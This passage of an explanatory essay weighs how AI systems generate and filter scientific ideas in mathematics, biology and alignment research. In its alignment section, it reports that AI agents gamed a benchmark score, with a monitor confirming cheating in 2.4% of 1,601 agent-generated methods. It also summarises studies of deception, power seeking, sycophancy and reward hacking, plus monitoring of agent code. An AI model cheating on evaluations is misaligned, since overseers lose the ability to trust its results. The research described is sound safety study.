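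That second result surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues, because simple agents had done poorly when they planned the project. They credit better language models and the compiler's feedback. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. So the judges and the shared database lowered the cost only on hard problems. The comparison can't show which version solves more problems overall, because it covers only problems the full version had already solved. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344.

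Generators have also needed fewer attempts as they improved. FunSearch drew millions of samples from small models and gained nothing from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and works better with better models. AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain much more information, so better models don't explain the whole reduction. By October 2026, OpenAI was getting most of its results from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. One agent can still try and abandon many ideas while it works, but this is very different from generating thousands of candidates and scoring them all.

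Feedback also matters. When Novikov and colleagues turned off the evolution in AlphaEvolve, so that the language model kept trying to improve the same starting program, the system did worse on both tasks they tested. This agrees with Si and colleagues' finding that a search with feedback beat best-of-N. The evidence is weaker for AlphaProof Nexus. Tsoukalas and colleagues believe the compiler's error messages were important, but they didn't report results for a version that had to write whole proofs without them.

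The case for boldness rests mostly on an observation by Georgiev and colleagues that AlphaEvolve sometimes did better with a mixture of strong and cheap models than with strong models alone. They suggest that the cheap models' ideas are worse on average but add variance. That would fit the ranking formula, but it remains a guess because they didn't measure the variance or say how often the mixture did better.

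Cheap models can also be worth using for their price alone. On one easy problem, a model that cost about a thirtieth as much per output token needed only about twice as many calls, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it was unable to produce the most elaborate constructions, and more attempts couldn't make up for that.

OpenAI's researchers were bold in a different way, because they chose problems they expected the model to fail on. A checker makes such attempts practical, though the one on Navier–Stokes was more likely to succeed than it seems. OpenAI began after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using AI models, including OpenAI's. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before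 it was released. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The winning ideas weren't always bold either. The paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. In such cases, the generator's main advantage may be its ability to carry a fairly ordinary idea through a very long argument without making a mistake it can't repair.

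## Deployed systems whose filter is an expert, a model or a laboratory

Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language, so a compiler can't check them. A language model judges each proof, and people check the ones that pass. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) counts the outcomes of a week-long run in December 2025 on the 700 problems then listed as open in Bloom's catalog of Erdős problems.

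### Aletheia's answers to 700 Erdős problems

The judge passed 212 answers. Twelve were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one, so only 13 solved the problem he intended.

Five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new. Two of them solved a whole problem, and three solved one part of a multi-part problem. Aletheia worked out another three that later turned out to be in older papers. For the other five problems, it found a published solution that the catalog had missed.

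| Pool of answers | Size | Answer the intended question | Seem to be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open problems | 700 | 1.9% or more | 0.7% or more |
| Passed by the judge and gradable | 200 | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 21% | 8% |
| Left after quick grading by people | 27 | 48% | 19% |

The first row gives minimums because nobody graded the answers the judge rejected, and some of those may have been good. A filter that passes 212 of 700 candidates can raise precision by a factor of at most 3.3. If Aletheia wrote an answer to every problem, its judge accepted at least 22% of the flawed ones. That is lenient, but with so few good answers, a stricter judge could easily have rejected some of them.

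People did the rest of the filtering. The initial graders, most of whom were not experts in the relevant areas, put speed ahead of accuracy and narrowed the answers to 27. Since 63 answers were technically correct, they must have set aside at least 36 correct ones, presumably because those answered the wrong question. Specialists on the team then studied the 27 closely and asked outside experts whether the solutions were new. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions, and most of the 18 come from universities and research institutes outside Google. The judge sent people about 16 answers for each one that answered an intended question, and about 42 for each one that seemed new.

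The longest and most arduous step was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed what Erdős meant. Checking the logic was easier. The count of new solutions was once nine, but it fell as the team and outside experts kept looking. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers another, though its writers seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the risk that a model may reproduce something from its training text without identifying or crediting the source.

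A proof checker couldn't have done this part of the job, because even a perfect test of correctness would have left the 63 answers in the table's third row, about four in five of them useless. AlphaProof Nexus had the same trouble with misstated definitions. Some of the waste looks avoidable. Most of the misreadings arose because nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on the catalog's website, which would have been easy to add to the prompt. In one of the harder cases, Aletheia correctly solved a problem exactly as Erdős had printed it in a 1995 paper, but outside experts then explained that his wording had been flawed.

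The successes were rare but not especially valuable. The team's experts think none of the five new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and they put some at the level of exercises for graduate students. A low success rate is therefore no sign that a generator is bold in the useful sense, since it can also result from unreliability on easy problems.

Feng and colleagues published the full count on Terence Tao's advice. They point out that claims about AI speeding up science usually present the cases where it helped and leave out the hours people spent checking answers that were wrong or already known.

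Aletheia did much better soon afterwards, in the First Proof challenge of February 2026. Mathematicians set ten research problems that they had kept unpublished so that no model could have trained on the answers. Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). At that success rate, people spend most of their checking time on correct proofs.

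### Ranking hypotheses before the lab tests them

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A bad answer in mathematics wastes a few hours of a reader's time, but a biology lab can't run 700 experiments to find 13 that matter. The lab needs a cheaper filter to screen ideas before it runs experiments.

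Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist directs a group of language-model agents that propose varied hypotheses and criticize, rank and revise them. The agents can propose bold hypotheses because only the top-ranked ones reach the lab. Google now offers the system to researchers as the Hypothesis Generation tool in *Gemini for Science*.

Co-Scientist's best-known laboratory test concerns liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat it. He picked two candidates based on his reading and decades of experience, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit. Two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring and helped liver cells regenerate.

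This is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If all five had been equally likely to work, and exactly two did, both would have been on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time by chance. The liver cells are also a stand-in for patients, and Scannell and Bosley's work on predictive validity is a reason to be careful about how much to infer from success in such a test. Still, the lab only needed Co-Scientist to rank drugs worth testing near the top, and the case shows that it did this for at least two.

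The other well-known case tested the ranking against an answer the researchers already had. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance, but had not published the result. In 2024 he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, and the first was his team's hypothesis, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

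An unpublished answer makes a good held-out test. Ordering the five hypotheses at random would put the right one first 20% of the time, so its presence on the list is more impressive than its rank. But this case can't show how often Co-Scientist ranks a wrong explanation first, which another lab would need to know before spending a year on the top suggestion. Both accounts also come from Google DeepMind, which has a strong incentive to report successes. The company is funding independent scientists to test hypotheses that its agents helped produce. If it also publishes the failures, that program could supply a success rate.

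Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim on page 10 of a report can invalidate the whole report, and that it can take a scientist with deep expertise to catch it. Google DeepMind considers the tradeoff between caution and originality in agents like Co-Scientist an unsolved problem, and suggests addressing it with better ways to measure novelty and closer links between agents and specialized scientific models.

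### Fewer wasted tests from a better generator

A lab can also run fewer tests by improving the generator. Claude, Anthropic's language model, designed binders, which are small proteins that latch tightly onto a target. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22–35% of its individual designs worked, whereas Anthropic puts the usual figure at 10–15%.

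Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that this step still takes weeks, whatever software produced the designs.

If designs succeeded independently, a lab would need 7 to 13 of them for a 95% chance of at least one working binder at Claude's rates, compared with 19 to 29 at the usual rates. In practice, designs for the same target tend to fail together, as the one unsuccessful target suggests, so the lab might need more. The usual rates also come from other projects, whose targets may have been harder.

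Claude's average and best results both improved, and some of its strongest designs bound several times more tightly than the best previously published result. In the earlier examples, a generator with a higher success rate was usually more conservative. A lab with a generator like Claude doesn't have to choose between bold and conservative.

### Anthropic's 950 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a much more open-ended search. Its new biology lab had agents search genetic databases for unusual molecular systems "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system*, 2026).

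Biologists usually search databases of this size with software that looks for relatives of a known system and sorts them by features chosen beforehand. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this software can't flag an oddity nobody thought to list, so even a systematic survey ends with an expert looking through the results by eye. There are now billions of protein sequences, too many for experts to look through.

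Yoon and colleagues had the agents survey reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and do the initial examination of the results. The agents could read the literature, run analyses and examine the raw DNA around an enzyme. Among the top candidates was a family found in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene was next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Transcripts of the session show that Claude noticed the odd repeats by reading the sequence directly, without being given a rule to look for them.

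MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that the system had about 950 agents and produced the result after 21 hours. If all the agents ran the whole time, they ran for about 20,000 hours in total, as many as one person works in ten years of full-time employment. Human scientists test the agents' reports by experiment. So the agents judge the candidates first, then humans judge them, and then the lab tests them, and each filter is slower than the one before it.

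The evidence so far shows that the repeats are active. When the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, it makes a lot of RNA from the repeats, and the RNA appears as separate units. Yoon and colleagues think the enzyme may work with a set of different RNAs. Nobody yet knows what the system is for, and Bassi (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that it may turn out to have no use.

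Anthropic compared the repeats to those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool, and some biologists objected. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding a cluster of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly later agreed. In their view, the agents sped up a step that wasn't slowing research. Finding out what the system does could take human scientists far longer than 21 hours.

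There is also a dispute about whether the result was new. An expert at the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Establishing novelty also took up most of the effort in the Aletheia project, and it is harder here because a search of the published literature would not reveal unpublished work. A lab that uses a model's proposals may have to check both whether an idea has been published and whether the model could have picked it up from somebody's private research.

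The agents flagged something that standard software would have missed, which is useful, but how useful the system is overall depends on the rest of its list. If most of the top candidates are real and unexplained, the system is a good filter for 1.9 billion clusters. If this family was the only interesting entry, biologists who follow up the others will spend a lot of time without finding anything new.

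### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Materials science ran into this problem earlier. In 2023, Google DeepMind's AI tool GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals. Google notes that each new stable crystal can take months of experiments. At one month per crystal, a thousand labs would need more than 180 years to work through the list, so its value depends almost entirely on whether a chemist can pick out the few crystals worth making.

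A large study suggests that many scientists are now in a milder version of this position. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of scientists. The scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a good deal of time spent checking AI output.

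In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a survey of 637 researchers. Of these, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time with AI, nearly nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

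Most of them still save time. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that on checking saves more than five hours overall. But the researchers surveyed came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, as Hall points out. They also estimated their own savings, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

Checking takes more time in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that health and life scientists spend the largest share of their saved time on it. For them, checking a prediction often means running the experiment. Automated labs could help, but James Zou of Stanford told Hall that they are expensive and so far mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

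A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad. Suppose a lab can test ten hypotheses a year, and AI increases its list from 20 to 100. If the new ideas are as good on average as the old ones, and the scores the lab uses to choose among them have a correlation of 0.3 with real quality, the average quality of the ten it tests rises from about 0.23 to 0.52 standard deviations above the mean, even though 90 hypotheses go untested. If the scores have no correlation with quality, the extra 80 hypotheses only make the list longer. If the new ideas are also worse on average, the lab tests worse ideas than it did without AI.

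Nobody knows which of these cases is typical, because the survey didn't measure how good the hypotheses were. Codreanu suspects that most are worth considering, since scientists bothered to list them. Codreanu also expects AI to help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value, though somebody has to decide how much each should count. Ranking by feasibility can consistently favor easy experiments with modest payoffs over uncertain, expensive ones.

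Limited room for experiments may already be making scientists more conservative, even when their AI tools are not, since a safe experiment is tempting when a lab can run only a few. Most of the researchers said AI had made their field more ambitious and broadened its research agenda, but about half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work.

Scientists use ChatGPT both to generate ideas and to evaluate them, according to OpenAI's data. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. When working on a specific question, they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests,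 and more often when the task needed more expertise. They may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, for example by testing code or looking up a reference.

### Using AI to check AI's work

The people who check AI output often didn't produce it. Nie and colleagues cite a warning by the mathematician Henry Cohn that releasing unverified AI-generated solutions can shift a lot of work onto other researchers. Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia project, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Labs share the same referees and editors, and a lab that sends them 100 weak papers uses up their time instead of its own, so it has little reason to filter its output first.

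AI can do more of the checking. The best-documented attempt is OSVerify, which examines suspected errors one at a time. In the benchmark tests described earlier, it left experts 46% fewer wrong solutions to read, on average, than voting did. Those tests used fairly weak models, which Nie and colleagues replaced with the strongest commercial ones for real research.

OSVerify first checked 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify also found errors in papers by human mathematicians, including papers already published in leading journals, which led to revisions.

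Nie and colleagues then paired OSVerify with a problem-solving AI system. The AI system wrote proofs, and OSVerify identified which attempts to abandon, with no proof checker involved. Together, the two systems proved three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, a framework for unifying results in number theory. Human experts have confirmed the proofs.

In another case, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. The human mathematicians and 12 rounds of review by Claude and GPT models had missed it, which fits the evidence on correlated errors. OSVerify found it by organizing its search differently.

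So AI can check research-level mathematics well enough to be worth using, and a lab with such a filter can use a bolder generator than a lab that relies on experts alone. But OSVerify rejects a solution if it confirms one serious error, and that rule might have thrown out the 11 preprints even though their conclusions were right. Mistakes in proofs can often be repaired, so it makes more sense to send the error back to the generator, as Aletheia does when its judge finds a flaw, and to reject the proof only if repeated repairs fail.

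Sending errors back carries the same risk as AlphaEvolve's searches, though, because a system that revises its proof until it passes the filter may end up with a mistake the filter can't detect. The experts who confirmed the three Langlands proofs were therefore an essential part of that system, as its held-out test.

A lab also has to decide how strict to make OSVerify, which requires solutions it already knows are correct. Mathematics has plenty of these. In a new field, a lab may have to borrow a threshold from a similar set of problems, and then it can't be sure how many good ideas OSVerify is rejecting.

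Better checking of correctness also removes only part of the work. Suppose it had rejected another 46% of the flawed answers that Aletheia's judge passed, along with 5% of the correct ones. People would have had about 134 gradable answers to read instead of 200, and the share that answered the intended question would have risen from 6.5% to about 9%. Nearly all of the 50 answers to the wrong question would have remained, because their logic was sound. The filter would need information about what Erdős meant to remove those, and about earlier work to remove the rediscoveries. AI can help with both, as Aletheia did when it found five published solutions that the catalog had missed. But the team still needed outside experts to point out that some of its apparently new solutions were already known.

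## Experiments with AI agents doing alignment research

Alignment researchers look for ways to catch models deceiving users, train models to behave better, and try to predict which fixes will still work when models are much more capable. Some of these jobs have a score that anyone can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists examples such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and various tasks that involve retraining small models. Whether a technique will keep working on smarter models is harder to score, and somebody still has to decide which scores are worth improving.

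### Five agents and ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, hallucination, power seeking and sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

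Four other agents surveyed the literature first. Each of the five then read the survey and the others' results, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its favorite as a short paper before seeing any score for it. A monitoring model read the code to check that the method didn't copy a stronger model's behavior or use benchmark data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. This cycle repeated for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

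Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

(trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on the third, its overall score is 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero, so agents gain nothing from a method that works on only one benchmark.

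A method also had to pass a capability check covering general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. It failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test was entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 to 300 questions per test, this let through drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but drops under all ten suggest a real loss that the check was too lenient to catch.

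The fixes carried over to tests the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden, and the top leaderboard method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and the chosen methods' gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in nearly all audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge grades the responses. Nobody used the audits to choose a method, so they are the cleanest of these tests, although the judge was also a language model.

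The gains varied a lot between failures. Chen and colleagues report that the winning method closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), 82% for deception, and only 26% for sycophancy. After the runs, a monitor confirmed cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, but in none of the winning ones.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents needed 6.4 hours of searching on average to do this. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

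The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues don't present it as a fair contest. The researchers submitted a written plan and never saw how it scored, whereas the agents saw a score after every attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A plan that helps on most benchmarks but neglects one gets a zero under this scoring, and a researcher who saw that zero could often have fixed the plan.

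The agents' winning score is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so the optimizer's curse applies to it. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise too high. The human ideas had less of this advantage, because there were only a handful for each failure and Chen and colleagues trained the model three times with each idea.

The agents outperformed the humans without having stranger ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both relied on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, and they differed mainly in refinements. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of easily obtained feedback than for the quality of the agents' first ideas.

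People's ideas also didn't help as starting points. In 30 more runs, an agent had to implement a human idea and then improve on it. These runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving a team of five agents five different human ideas made no difference either. But the agents could drop a human idea after giving it a fair try, so they may have ended up using the same methods wherever they started.

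### Narrow searches that kept improving

Chen and colleagues did not find that the agents made more progress when they explored more widely, as would be expected if bold generators were always better with a good filter. They sorted the methods for each failure into the families common in the literature and measured variety by Shannon entropy, which is zero when every method belongs to one family, 0.14 bits when 98% belong to one family and 2% to another, and 2 bits when methods are spread evenly over four families. During the runs, variety stayed flat or fell slightly while the scores kept rising.

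Agents working on the same failure usually settled on one family of methods, and the literature largely determined which. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a paper from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor one of two answers. On two other failures, though, the agents switched to preference optimization when it started to score better.

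This evidence against boldness is weaker than it looks. The best score so far cannot fall during a search, whatever happens to variety. All ten searches were also fairly narrow, so there was no really broad search for comparison. And because the families came from existing papers, this measure could misclassify a method with a new mechanism as a variation on an old one.

The results do show that agents can make a lot of progress on well-studied problems by refining a known approach. The least convincing example is sycophancy, where the agents tried 221 methods, nearly all from one family, and closed only about a quarter of the gap. Either the remaining gap is very hard to close or the agents were trying the wrong kind of method.

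Chen and colleagues tested a bolder search on sycophancy and power seeking, in which an agent could try a method only if a language-model judge rated it novel enough. The novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. This rise is unsurprising, since the judge had already rejected familiar methods. More interestingly, the bolder agents did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks they were optimizing.

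In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. With only two cases, this could easily be chance. Still, requiring novelty seems to have done the agents little harm when each failed idea took half an hour on one GPU. Failed ideas would waste much more time in a lab whose experiments take months.

The choice of benchmarks mattered more. When Chen and colleagues had the agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvements didn't generalize. So this study provides better evidence for variety in the filter than for variety in the ideas.

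Sharing information also seems to have helped, even though it probably made the agents more alike. In tests on sycophancy, stopping the agents from reading one another's results reduced the share of the gap they closed by about six percentage points, and removing the literature survey reduced it by nearly nine. Each figure comes from a single run, so neither is reliable. In Zollman's model, by contrast, scientists who shared everything were more likely to abandon the better treatment after a run of bad luck. This is less of a risk for agents that can repeat an experiment in half an hour, as long as the experiment is actually repeated.

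### Nine agents on a single measure

An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), gave agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The study measured success by the "performance gap recovered", which is 0 if the strong student does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80%, a score of 0.5 means the student is right 70% of the time.

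According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising methods from earlier work and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Starting from there, the agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The humans and agents had the same kind of feedback this time, so the result is stronger evidence that agents can outperform people on a problem where results can be scored.

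The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* adds that the nine agents each had a deliberately vague starting direction, and that the results disappeared in production. The agents had been raising one measure on small open models. Relying on one measure may explain the failure, given Chen and colleagues' trouble with single benchmarks, though a method can also fail on a larger model for reasons unrelated to the measure.

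Chen and colleagues have since tried their approach on something closer to a real product. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data that would fix all ten failures at once in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% in the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably a little too high because the search aimed to improve the audit score, so the audits were no longer an independent test. The ten failures also don't cover everything that Anthropic's full training is meant to achieve.

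In both studies, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, said the only meaningful human role in Wen and colleagues' work was proposing research directions. But labs may not lack proposals. Wen and colleagues say they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them, so someone has to choose which ones to pursue.

### Choosing between safety proposals

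In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can make that choice. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for an Anthropic fellowship program. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted the proposals, added some questions of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in response. Ten safety researchers scored these from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal. Each researcher first worked alone, spending about six minutes per proposal. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal and revised their scores.

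The benchmark contains 92 pairs drawn from 50 of the proposals. A pair qualified if one researcher had scored both proposals with strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference is the label. To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues compared the labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

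The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and the lowest score was about 41%. Fable 5 may not be much better than guessing either. If all 19 models on the benchmark's main chart had guessed independently, we'd expect the luckiest to get about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it had to score one proposal at a time, which is some evidence that its judgment is real.

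Doing well at other work doesn't seem to be enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that made models worse judges. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to.

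The second habit is a bigger problem for a lab than the overall score suggests. Fable 5 was right on 60% of all pairs and 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. A lab that asks a bold generator for 100 solutions to one problem needs its judge to make this second kind of comparison. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so the lab should probably hide it, but 18 pairs are too few to say how much that would help.

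### How discussion changed the researchers' agreement

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgments made with strong confidence, and higher when a gap of two points was required.

Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. It rose only for strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and with about 70 comparisons in each group, that rise could be due to chance. The discussions may have helped the researchers learn when they had good reason to be confident.

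According to transcripts of the discussions, about a quarter of the disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal or found the text confusing, which more discussion or clearer writing can fix. Rereading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, or the 21% that came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count.

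The comparison also favors the people somewhat, because they discussed the proposals and the models didn't. The best model does worse on the benchmark than researchers who have talked a proposal over and feel sure about it, but this doesn't show that it does worse than one researcher reading alone.

### What these judges would do for a bold generator

Under the earlier conversion for pairwise accuracy, 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 and 77% to about 0.75. The table applies these correlations to the earlier example, in which the bold generator's ideas have lower average quality but twice the spread. It shows the expected quality of the idea each judge would pick from 100 ideas.

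| Judge and pairs | Accuracy | Correlation | Bold generator's pick | Conservative generator's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, all 92 pairs | 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Fable 5, pairs from different questions | 69% | 0.56 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Researchers, benchmark pairs | 77% | 0.75 | 2.76 | 1.88 |
| Researchers, different questions, any gap in scores | 64% | 0.43 | 1.14 | 1.07 |

The bold generator loses to the other generator when Fable 5 is the judge, but wins easily when the researchers judge. With 1,000 ideas and Fable 5 as the judge, the two generators are about even.

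The researchers' figure of 0.75 is too high, though, because Baig and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with a large gap in scores, which are the easy ones. When any pair with different scores counts (last row of the table), the researchers' agreement on proposals from different questions falls to 64%, and the bold generator is only just ahead.

Even that row covers only judgments made with strong confidence, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion between proposals answering the same question. A lab that needs a verdict on every idea can't use only those judgments. Agreement over all 353 was no better than chance, so a lab with a judge like that should use the conservative generator.

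The estimates for the models are just as uncertain. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's accuracy is about ten percentage points either way, so its correlation could be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6. That range is too wide to tell whether Fable 5 reaches the 0.40 that the bold generator needs.

These figures also measure agreement with researchers' opinions rather than the real quality of the proposals. If researchers make independent mistakes, they will agree with each other less than they agree with the truth, and the table will understate their accuracy. A correlation of 0.43 between two equally good researchers would then mean that each one's judgments had a correlation of about 0.65 with real quality. But if researchers share a mistaken idea about what makes safety research useful, they will agree and still be wrong. The ten researchers came from two organizations, and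 nobody has carried out the proposals to see which were worth doing.

### Judgment when experiments give the answer

Models show much better research judgment when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems typical of AI development. The model being tested designed each experiment, then used the results to plan the next one. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

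Sherburn scored the models by how efficiently they used computing time. A model that matches an expert's result using half as much computing time on experiments scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 against the best human attempt on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the average expert.

Models showed good judgment about AI development in TasteVal and bad judgment about safety in TASTE, but the two tests differed in more than subject. TasteVal gave models feedback after every experiment and compared final results, whereas TASTE asked for a verdict in advance and compared it with a person's. Nobody has given the same models safety problems with feedback and development proposals without it. Chen and colleagues' agents did very well on safety problems that had a score, which suggests that feedback accounts for much of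 the difference.

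## Arguments over whether alignment ideas can be checked

When an alignment idea has no score, a lab has to rely on somebody's opinion of it. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a plan that depends heavily on such opinions. People would build an AI system that can help develop better alignment techniques, rather than try to solve the whole problem at once. They would then spend more time checking research and less time producing it. This saves effort only if good alignment research is easier to recognize than to produce.

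### Leike's case that checking is easier

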